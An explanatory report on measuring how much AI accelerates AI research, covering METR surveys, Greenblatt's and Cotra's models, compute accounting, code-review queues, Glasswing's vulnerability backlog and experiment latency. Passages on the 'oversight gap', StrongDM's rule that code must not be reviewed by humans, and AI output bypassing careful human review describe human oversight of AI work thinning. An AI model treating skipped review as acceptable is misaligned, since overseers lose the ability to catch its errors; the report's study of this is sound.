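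AI can also speed up people's work more than it increases the value of that work. In a METR (2026) survey about the use of AI tools, the median participant reported working three times as fast, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

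In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

Everyone did the same task, so nobody could inflate the result by taking on extra work of little value. But both groups had AI, so the factor of 1.8 measures only the gain from using the newer model, and the total gain over working without AI could be much larger. The task was also clearly defined, and METR counted only the hours people worked, so the result excludes time spent waiting for the computer.

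Anthropic has its models work without human help to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Progress on this one well-defined step has been far greater than the doubling METR found for model development as a whole, as Amdahl's law predicts when other steps limit the overall speedup.

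### Why doubled progress needs much more than doubled labor

A company improves its models by doing research, which takes both labor and compute for experiments, and by using more compute for the final training runs. AI assistance directly speeds up only the labor, so even if everyone at Anthropic worked twice as fast, the models would improve less than twice as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the difference in April 2026, in response to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of research depends on serial labor acceleration and experiment compute, both relative to their earlier levels:

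research progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labor and experiment compute doubles progress. If labor becomes four times faster and experiment compute stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

To get from research to AI progress as a whole, Greenblatt assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which continue to grow at their old pace. If algorithms improve 2.15 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. For AI progress to be twice as fast as before, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labor acceleration of about 5.3.

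Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labor | Research speedup from 4x labor | Speedup of AI progress | Labor acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

This is a Cobb-Douglas model, so a shortage of experiment compute slows research but never caps it. Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The model also describes the pace of research at only one moment and doesn't account for good ideas becoming harder to find.

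Anthropic had a much less alarming view of its own survey. It estimated that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about a fortyfold gain, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate. In the model above, a fortyfold labor acceleration would make AI progress more than five times as fast. According to Greenblatt, a doubling takes around an eightfold acceleration in the AI Futures Project's model.

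#### The April estimates are out of date

Greenblatt didn't believe that Anthropic's staff worked four times as fast in April. Greenblatt's best guess was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55, which the model converts into AI progress about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the fourfold figure were true, Greenblatt would have expected AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, according to a forecast published by Redwood Research.

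AI progress sped up more than the April guess of 1.2 implied. In July, Kwa inferred from the growth in Anthropic's code that its researchers were more than twice as productive. In late September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of AI progress of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate of about two followed in November. The April guess is now useful mainly as a record of how much informed observers underestimated the acceleration. The formula is still used because it converts a labor gain of any size into AI progress.

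### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Cotra worked backward from METR's finding to calculate how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

AI developers sometimes call a better algorithm a compute multiplier because it has the same effect as a larger training run. A model's capabilities depend on the product of these multipliers and its training compute, so the two growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra growth has to come from the multipliers. To double the total under Greenblatt's split, the multipliers' growth rate has to rise from two thirds of the old total to five thirds, a 2.5-fold increase. If multipliers accounted for only half of past progress, their growth rate would have to triple. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens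 it to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration are both uncertain.

Finding the multipliers takes labor and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which means each has an exponent of 0.5. Labor then has to rise by the square of the research speedup, so a twofold to threefold speedup requires four to nine times as much labor.

The final adjustment is for ideas becoming harder to find. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computers. A company that moves faster uses up the easier ideas faster, but its human workforce still grows at about the old rate. Suppose, leaving compute aside, that a company must increase its labor by half every year to keep a steady pace. At twice that pace, it needs 2.25 times as much labor after a year. Hiring supplies 1.5 times as much, so AI's contribution must also grow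 by half to maintain the doubled pace. Since Anthropic had been moving faster for months, Cotra concludes that the labor acceleration in October was perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls this very uncertain and says substantially more or less is plausible. The result is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the match is weak confirmation. In Greenblatt's formula, making labor 12 times faster makes AI progress almost three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considered unsurprising. The polls are consistent with a doubling in the speed of AI progress only if ideas have already become much harder to find, or if staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

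A tenfold serial gain is also an extraordinary claim. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

### What a tenfold gain would mean for Amdahl's law

If researchers really work as though they were ten times faster, the steps AI doesn't speed up must have taken little of their time. Under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, the speedup can't exceed 1/s, where s is the share of time those steps took before AI. A tenfold speedup therefore means s was at most 10%, and it could be that high only if the other steps now take no time. If AI makes the other steps 20 times faster, s was only about 5%.

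This is a share of researchers' working hours, not calendar time, because the models count experiments separately. In the 100-day project, people work for 75 days, and AI doesn't speed up 25 of them. The gated share of their labor is therefore a third, so their labor could become at most three times as productive, which rules out a tenfold gain.

One way to reconcile the two is that AI now helps with much more than coding and analysis, and there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so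 the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. But if AI can give useful advice on what to try next, that step limits the speed of research less than it used to.

Researchers can also work around the slow steps. For example, the researcher who used to skip experiments now tries them. The thinking behind each experiment may take as long as before, but researchers need less of it when ideas are easy to test. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a tenfold gain is possible even if slow steps make up as much as 32% of the work.

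Alternatively, the tenfold figure may be too high. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents to convert several possible speedups of AI progress into labor gains, assuming that AI caused the whole speedup and that compute grew as before. The last row uses Cotra's estimate instead.

| Speedup of AI progress | Labor acceleration needed | Largest gated share of labor, σ = 0 | Largest gated share, σ = 0.5 |
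|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 51% | 71% |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 43% | 65% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 19% | 43% |
| 3 | 12.4 | 8% | 28% |
| 2 (Cotra's estimate) | 10 | 10% | 32% |

At the low end of METR's range, the figures are consistent with the strictest form of Amdahl's law combined with researchers spending half their time on work that AI can't speed up. At METR's central estimate, the figures are inconsistent with that combination under either set of exponents. METR's uncertainty about the speedup therefore leaves the share of time spent on such work almost unknown, even if the conversion is correct.

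### Did extra compute do part of the work?

Both conversions assume that Anthropic's compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that it grew faster and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

A company that makes its researchers faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute, because they come up with more ideas worth testing and each additional computer becomes more valuable. If the price per computer stays constant, the company should increase compute by the same factor as effective labor. If AI makes labor K times faster and the company also increases research compute K times, Greenblatt's formula gives a research speedup of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55% of that speedup and compute for 45%.

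Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, divides the 80% that METR credits to AI into 44 percentage points from faster labor and 36 from extra compute. The remaining 20% has other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that this does not cover compute for experiments.

If Tadepalli is right, the labor gain is also much smaller than Cotra thinks. Algorithms still have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double AI progress, but when labor and experiment compute rise together, each has to rise only 2.5-fold. Under a strict reading of Amdahl's law, the gated share can then be as high as 40%, before any adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

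The weakest assumption is that the cost of compute is constant. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and both can become more expensive as Anthropic needs more. If the cost rose more steeply, Anthropic would add less compute and AI's share would be larger. As Barlark reports, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labor and compute are harder to substitute than the formula assumes, AI's share would stay below 75% even if the cost rose fourfold.

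Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. Tadepalli doubts this because allocating compute is one of an AI company's most important decisions, and a share of 80% would mean that Anthropic had made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a year. METR's figure would also be plausible if labor mattered far more than experiments, with an exponent of about 0.9. Tadepalli finds that exponent implausible because AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute.

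Tadepalli and METR may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic would have had much less use for the extra computers without AI, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the computers' contribution. But measuring how much faster researchers have become, and therefore how small their gated share is, requires removing the effect of the computers. Tadepalli's accounting is the right one for that purpose, though its numbers depend on how much compute Anthropic added.

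No public data establish how much AI has sped up capabilities research. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With that increase, Anthropic could afford many more experiments, but the total also includes spending on training and serving customers.

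The dispute affects how to interpret METR's finding about bottlenecks. METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can keep buying more. One researcher METR interviewed said that only ideas and compute held them back, no longer code. If so, money can ease a bottleneck in capabilities research, and a government could slow that research by limiting research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. A record of experiment compute going back to 2024 would show how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from faster researchers.

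## What happens when AI output outruns human review?

Amdahl's formula treats a slow step as a fixed delay, like the 15 days of review and write-up in the 100-day project. But a team that produces more with AI also sends its reviewers more work, so each piece may wait longer than before. A calculation based on the original review time can therefore underestimate the delay.

### A review queue in numbers

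Suppose a team's reviewers can check 10 items a day on average. Items arrive at random times, some take longer to check than others, and the reviewers take them in order. If c is the number of items they can check per day and a is the number that arrive, the simplest queueing model gives:

average time from submission to approval = 1/(c − a) days

| Arrivals per day | Average time to approval | Average number of unfinished items |
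|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | keeps growing | grows by 2 a day |

The delay depends on the reviewers' spare capacity, c − a. Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds 19% more work but cuts spare capacity from 2 items a day to half an item, so the delay quadruples. At 12 arrivals a day, the reviewers have no spare capacity, so after 100 working days, 200 items are waiting and a new one takes about 20 days to get through.

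AI can even make each item take longer to finish. Suppose an item takes a day to write and, when the team submits 8 items a day, half a day to get through review. AI cuts the writing time to a tenth of a day, and the team now submits 9.5 items a day. The longer queue raises the review time to 2 days. The team finishes 19% more items, but each one takes 2.1 days instead of 1.5.

The team could avoid this by spending the hours it saves on review. Say it has 50 working hours a day, and each item used to take four hours to write and one to review, which allowed 10 items a day. If AI makes writing ten times faster, an item takes 1.4 hours and the team can finish about 36 a day. That speedup of 3.6 matches Amdahl's formula for a gated share of 0.2. But the team now has to spend 71% of its time on review, up from 20%. If it keeps reviewing for only 10 hours a day, it still finishes only 10 items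 a day.

A team that receives 12 items a day and can review only 10 has to accept longer waits, lighter review or less output. To return to a half-day delay, it needs the capacity to review 14 items a day, which means making each review 29% shorter. Letting four of the 12 items skip review would also bring the delay back to half a day. The team could instead submit only 8 items a day, which keeps the old standard and delay but gives up most of the output AI could add.

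### Code review at two companies

In June 2026, Anthropic called its code-review bottleneck a "signature of Amdahl's law". It didn't publish how long code changes wait for review or how many a person still reads. Anthropic also described having far more new ideas and tools than its staff could pursue, so people had become a bottleneck in choosing work as well as in checking it.

Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. The company retrospectively estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review seems to be a useful addition to human review. The test doesn't show that AI review could replace human review, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught. METR later found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration,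 which suggests that code review was slowing Anthropic down without stopping it, or that the company had already eased the problem.

Much better data come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It analyzes 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

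By the end, each active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. The 1.46 estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

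The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

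Reviews with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. If a comment is a fair sign of careful reading, people did not get much faster at careful review. AI reviewers covered the shortfall, and the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%.

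The company first accepted longer waits and then lighter review. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful human review. The shorter overall delay therefore didn't show that the company had solved its review problem.

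Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps much of the old human review added little, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear. The measures used by He and colleagues can't settle this because they miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

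The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may gain less. More importantly for research, broken software often fails a test or annoys a customer, but a wrong research conclusion may cause no visible problem for years. Research teams that skipped human review at the same rate would be less likely to notice their mistakes, especially in safety research, where results are often hard to check.

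Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the volume of AI-assisted code can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also quotes the most extreme response, the software company StrongDM's rule for its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Nobody has published comparable figures for AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by freeing researchers to check more work and by leaving detailed logs of what the AI did. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to check and by leaving researchers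 with less hands-on knowledge of the systems they are checking. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time and to look back at how well their oversight worked.

### From code to finished software

Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of AI's effect remains at each step. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and compared the two groups' output 21 to 30 weeks after the first group adopted the tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits files under the developer's supervision.

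| Weekly output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The headline comparison between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates the loss. The 180% includes the effect of agents that work unsupervised, but the 30% doesn't, because the researchers couldn't isolate those agents' contribution to releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

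The elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and human effort is estimated from the autocomplete column alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later step must have come through the earlier steps. In the model, each step combines the previous step's output with a fixed amount of human effort. At the estimated values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of finished files by at most 59%. Autocomplete's 51% gain was close to that limit. Interactive agents far exceeded it, so they must also be doing some of the later work, and the human bottleneck has moved closer to the release.

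Demirer, Musolff and Yang call these parameters suggestive because they fitted a very simple model to a few numbers. The study also doesn't measure how long anyone spent on review. Developers may have written more code that they never meant to release, or the extra code may have been less useful. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, which could mean that the apps were worse or that users were slow to find them. For research, the study doesn't show how many extra experiments would lead to a finding.

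### Security flaws waiting for people

Searching for security flaws resembles research more than building a product does, because each suspected flaw is a claim that someone has to verify. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source projects.

By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them, or about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, the people who look after the projects, and they had fixed 629. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". The previous month, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 suspected flaws, with about 6,000 reviewed. Between the two counts, the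 models added almost 9,000 suspected flaws and people checked a few hundred.

A second queue has formed at the maintainers. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, quoted the count from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers received about 21 reports a day over this period and fixed about three. The comparison is rough because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers have also had little time to fix the problems in recent reports.

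This program has had a backlog, lighter review and reduced output. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside firms' check, partly because some maintainers asked for unchecked findings. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes, and Anthropic now considers how many reports a maintainer already has.

Critics think the program moves too much of the work onto maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. This doesn't directly contradict the 94% confirmation rate, which counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck also counts only 217 fixes. In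 *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found the criticism only partly justified. Even by Anthropic's count, there are eight reports for every fix.

The program shows that human checking can become the bottleneck even when claims are fairly easy to test. A security firm can often reproduce a crash, whereas few research conclusions can be checked so directly. But the maintainers' backlog is weaker evidence about AI companies, which can pay for more reviewers and decide what those reviewers work on. Companies that fix their own products have kept up better. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual.

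### The novelty bottleneck

Better AI might reduce the checking that each piece of work needs, which would shrink the queue. But Liang argues that total human effort will still grow in proportion to the size of the task, as long as some of the decisions are new to the AI.

The model divides a task into E decisions. A fraction of them, ν, are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants and the person has to specify it. People also spend effort on checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces the AI can handle. If v, r and d are the average effort per decision that these three activities take, then:

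human effort = (ν + v + r + d) × E

A task twice as large therefore takes twice the human effort. Better AI lowers the number in parentheses, but human effort still grows with the size of the task unless all four terms fall to zero.

One of Liang's simulations sets ν at 0.3 and counts the effort of specifying one novel decision as one unit. With a weak AI, people spend 0.84 units per decision, of which 0.49 go to correcting errors. A much more accurate AI that catches most of its own mistakes brings the total down to 0.36. Of that, 0.30 units go to specifying novel decisions, so further improvements in accuracy could save very little unless the AI also learned to predict more of what people want.

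The same logic applies to teams, because colleagues have to absorb each other's output. Liang gives an example with invented figures for coordination overhead. AI that makes each person ten times as productive cuts the best team size from 100 people to 18, and the project finishes only 1.8 times faster because each person produces far more for the others to integrate.

#### Which assumptions matter?

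The result depends mainly on the assumption that ν and the other terms stay the same as a task grows. Liang acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The simulations use the same assumption, so they confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real work.

The model could be wrong in several ways. One high-level choice can settle many later ones, as when a team agrees on a coding standard. Automated tests or formal proofs can check a large output with little human effort, although somebody still has to decide what to test. The AI might also learn during the task. Suppose the chance that it needs help is 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. A task with 1,000 decisions would then need human help about 7.5 times on average, and one with 10,000 only about 9.8 times. Liang considers this kind of learning the most likely way for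 the model to be wrong, but thinks it would take a breakthrough in how AI systems work.

Even where human effort grows in proportion to the task, the proportion can become very small. Liang calculates how often a person must check a long chain of steps for each stretch between checks to have at least an 80% chance of containing no errors. If the AI gets 95% of steps right, the person has to check every four steps, and at 99%, every 22. Liang thinks progress will be slow because each further cut in the error rate takes about as much engineering as the last. But the same formula gives a check only every 223 steps at 99.9%, so each tenfold cut in errors makes checks about ten times rarer. A company would care far more about that reduction than about still needing twice as many checks for a task twice as long.

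Liang accepts that ν will shrink as AI systems learn more and new kinds of work become routine. As in Tadepalli's model, the limit on research therefore depends on how quickly the human share falls, which Liang doesn't estimate.

That share may fall most slowly in exploratory research. The model assumes that people know what they want before the AI starts, but researchers often find out only when they see the first results. An unexpected result can change which question is worth asking, and somebody has to understand it before choosing the next experiment. Liang argues that human effort in such work can't fall below the rate at which new information arrives, so an AI that produces surprising results faster also creates more decisions for people to make.

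## How much research has to happen in sequence?

Some research would be slow even if it never had to wait for a person. A team often can't design its next experiment until it has the result of the last one, so the length of each experiment limits how fast the team can work. Ideas can also depend on earlier ideas. For example, someone had to invent transformers, the networks behind today's language models, before anyone could work out how to run them with less compute.

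An AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person can work through a chain of ideas in a thirtieth of the time, if it can do that kind of thinking at all. It still has to wait three days for a three-day experiment, though in that time it can do as much thinking as a person could in 90 days.

### Ten experiments in a row

Suppose a question takes ten three-day experiments to answer, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. The experiments take 30 days, no matter how many others run in parallel. If a researcher also needs a day per experiment to study the result and plan the next step, the total is 40 days. If AI cuts that day to an hour, the total falls to just over 30 days, a speedup of 1.3.

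Suppose a project needs ten three-day experiments, and each result determines which experiment comes next. Running them one at a time takes 30 days. More computers help only if the team starts follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If each experiment has two possible results, the team can run the first experiment and both possible follow-ups at once. Each round of three experiments then covers two steps, so the answer arrives after 15 days. To get it in three days, the team would have to run all 1,023 experiments that it might need. The method also fails if an experiment produces a result that nobody planned for.

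Smaller experiments are often a cheaper way to save time. If each test on a small model takes one day, a chain of ten takes ten days, plus three for a full-size check at the end. However, findings from small models don't always hold for large ones. If each of the ten findings independently has a 95% chance of carrying over, the chance that all of them do is 60%. At 90% each, it is 35%. When the final check fails, the team also has to find out which findings didn't carry over.

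In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an AI agent asked to design an image-recognition model had this problem. The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, one at a time. Three of the training choices it made for a small model and an easy dataset were wrong for a larger model and a harder dataset. For example, training on blends of two images lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first setting and raised it by 0.8 in the second. The agent didn't recheck such choices until a person told it to.

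This agent could have run many of its experiments in parallel. The median experiment took 2.5 hours, although the longest took six days. Safdar and Saadeldin chose to run them one at a time to make the effect of each change clear. In the first phase, the agent tried 42 changes and kept 15. After each rejected change, it went back to the previous model, so with more computers it could have tested all the changes between two successes at the same time. That would have reduced 42 rounds to about 15, or somewhat more if the agent needed to learn from its failures to find better ideas. The first change produced about 80% of the total improvement on the easy dataset, so most of the later rounds went into small refinements.

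### How long AI agents wait

AI agents that do research on their own already spend most of their time on experiments. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three agents as they produced whole papers, which took 4 to 13 hours on average. The experiment stage, which includes repairing failed runs, took 67% to 83% of that time.

*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) reports waiting time separately for agents that prepare data, train models and submit them for grading. Waiting and grading took 76% to 91% of the time when the goal was a better score on a mathematics test, and 69% to 92% on another benchmark. Even an agent that did everything else instantly would therefore finish only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast.

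Experiments take up a smaller share of research time when they are short. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), each round of simulations took 15 to 30 seconds, plus the time a language model needed to write the strategies to simulate. The AI researcher's own reading, planning and editing took 41% of the total 62 hours, so a faster AI researcher would have saved substantial time.

Running agents in parallel increases the number of experiments but doesn't shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the last. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) compared one agent with a team of ten that shared their results, on a task that limited each training run to ten minutes. The single agent finished 2.26 trials an hour and the team finished 18.15, about eight times as many. But each agent in the team took about 33 minutes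 per trial, while the single agent took about 27. At those rates, a series of ten dependent trials would take about 5.5 hours in the team and 4.4 hours alone.

All four studies used much smaller experiments than those an AI company runs to decide how to train its best model. No company has published how long its experiments take or how often one has to wait for another. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes limit AI progress.

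### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company has enough extra compute to run the copies, so it gets 900 times as much thinking without cutting back on experiments.

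Most of the researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. This can mean either the wait for computers or the length of the run itself. One researcher described a backlog of jobs that more computers would clear. Even with no backlog, a long run would remain a constraint if its result determines the next experiment.

They guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If the copies make everything except waiting 30 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that waiting takes up 48% of the original time for a twofold gain, and less than 2% for a twentyfold gain.

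The researchers also disagreed about how much of the wait better planning could avoid. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI might find more of those. Small experiments would speed up most, since writing their code takes longer than running it. But some methods only work on large models. RLHF, for example, improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on GPT-2 could have dropped it.

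Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also date from March 2024, before AI agents did much research. They help identify what might slow research down, but the numbers are guesses about a situation none of the five had seen.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) reverses the question, asking how much slower progress would be if researchers were slower, fewer and less able than they are. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing.

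| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

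AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should also progress at least about ten times faster than NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to achieve very little and AI researchers to add very little has to explain why extra speed stops being useful just above the human level.

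The thought experiment leaves out experiment latency, the time an experiment takes to run. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp could spend five of its 50 years on one training run with 50,000 chips. A real company would have to fit the same run into about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be split across that many. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, so their estimate measures the value of more and better thinking when experiments never delay it. A company with long chains of slow experiments would gain less.

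#### Objections

Extra thinking may speed up research less than a shortage of it would slow research down. Greenblatt and Lifland compare research to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help. Similarly, AI companies might already have about the right balance of researchers and computers. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and has remained useful throughout.

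A commenter replied that progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than on total computing. That number hasn't grown much, the commenter argued, because the models have grown too. Another commenter on *Slow corporations* supported this by citing an interview in which Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, said that changes that help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Companies therefore have to keep making expensive large runs to find out which ideas still work at those scales.

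Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, so that many more of its experiments would be close to full size. It might train that model with a thousandth of the compute and give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The critic found this plausible. If AI researchers made progress 20 times faster at the smaller scale, they could make up four years of progress in about ten weeks.

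The comparison with SlowCorp may also be unfair. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and one week to use them, which is too short for a normal large training run. A commenter argued that SlowCorp would fail mainly because companies with far more staff per chip developed today's methods. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's constraints, researchers would have automated more of their work and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slow, but nobody knows how slow, so its failure is weak evidence about whether AutomatedCorp would succeed.

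Another commenter pointed out that the two sides have different views of how discoveries depend on one another. If discoveries form a long, narrow chain, more and faster researchers soon end up waiting for the same step, but if each discovery can be reached by many routes, they can work around a slow step. Greenblatt doubted that simple models of such chains would add much to what could be learned from how AI companies divide up their research today. That evidence would bear directly on the question, but companies haven't published it.

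### Could sequence prevent runaway progress?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses the robot-factory example from the first section to argue that most forecasts of an intelligence explosion leave out a limit on how much research a field can usefully do at once. Better tools raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes in parallel, and faster chips shorten experiments that can't be sped up by adding more chips.

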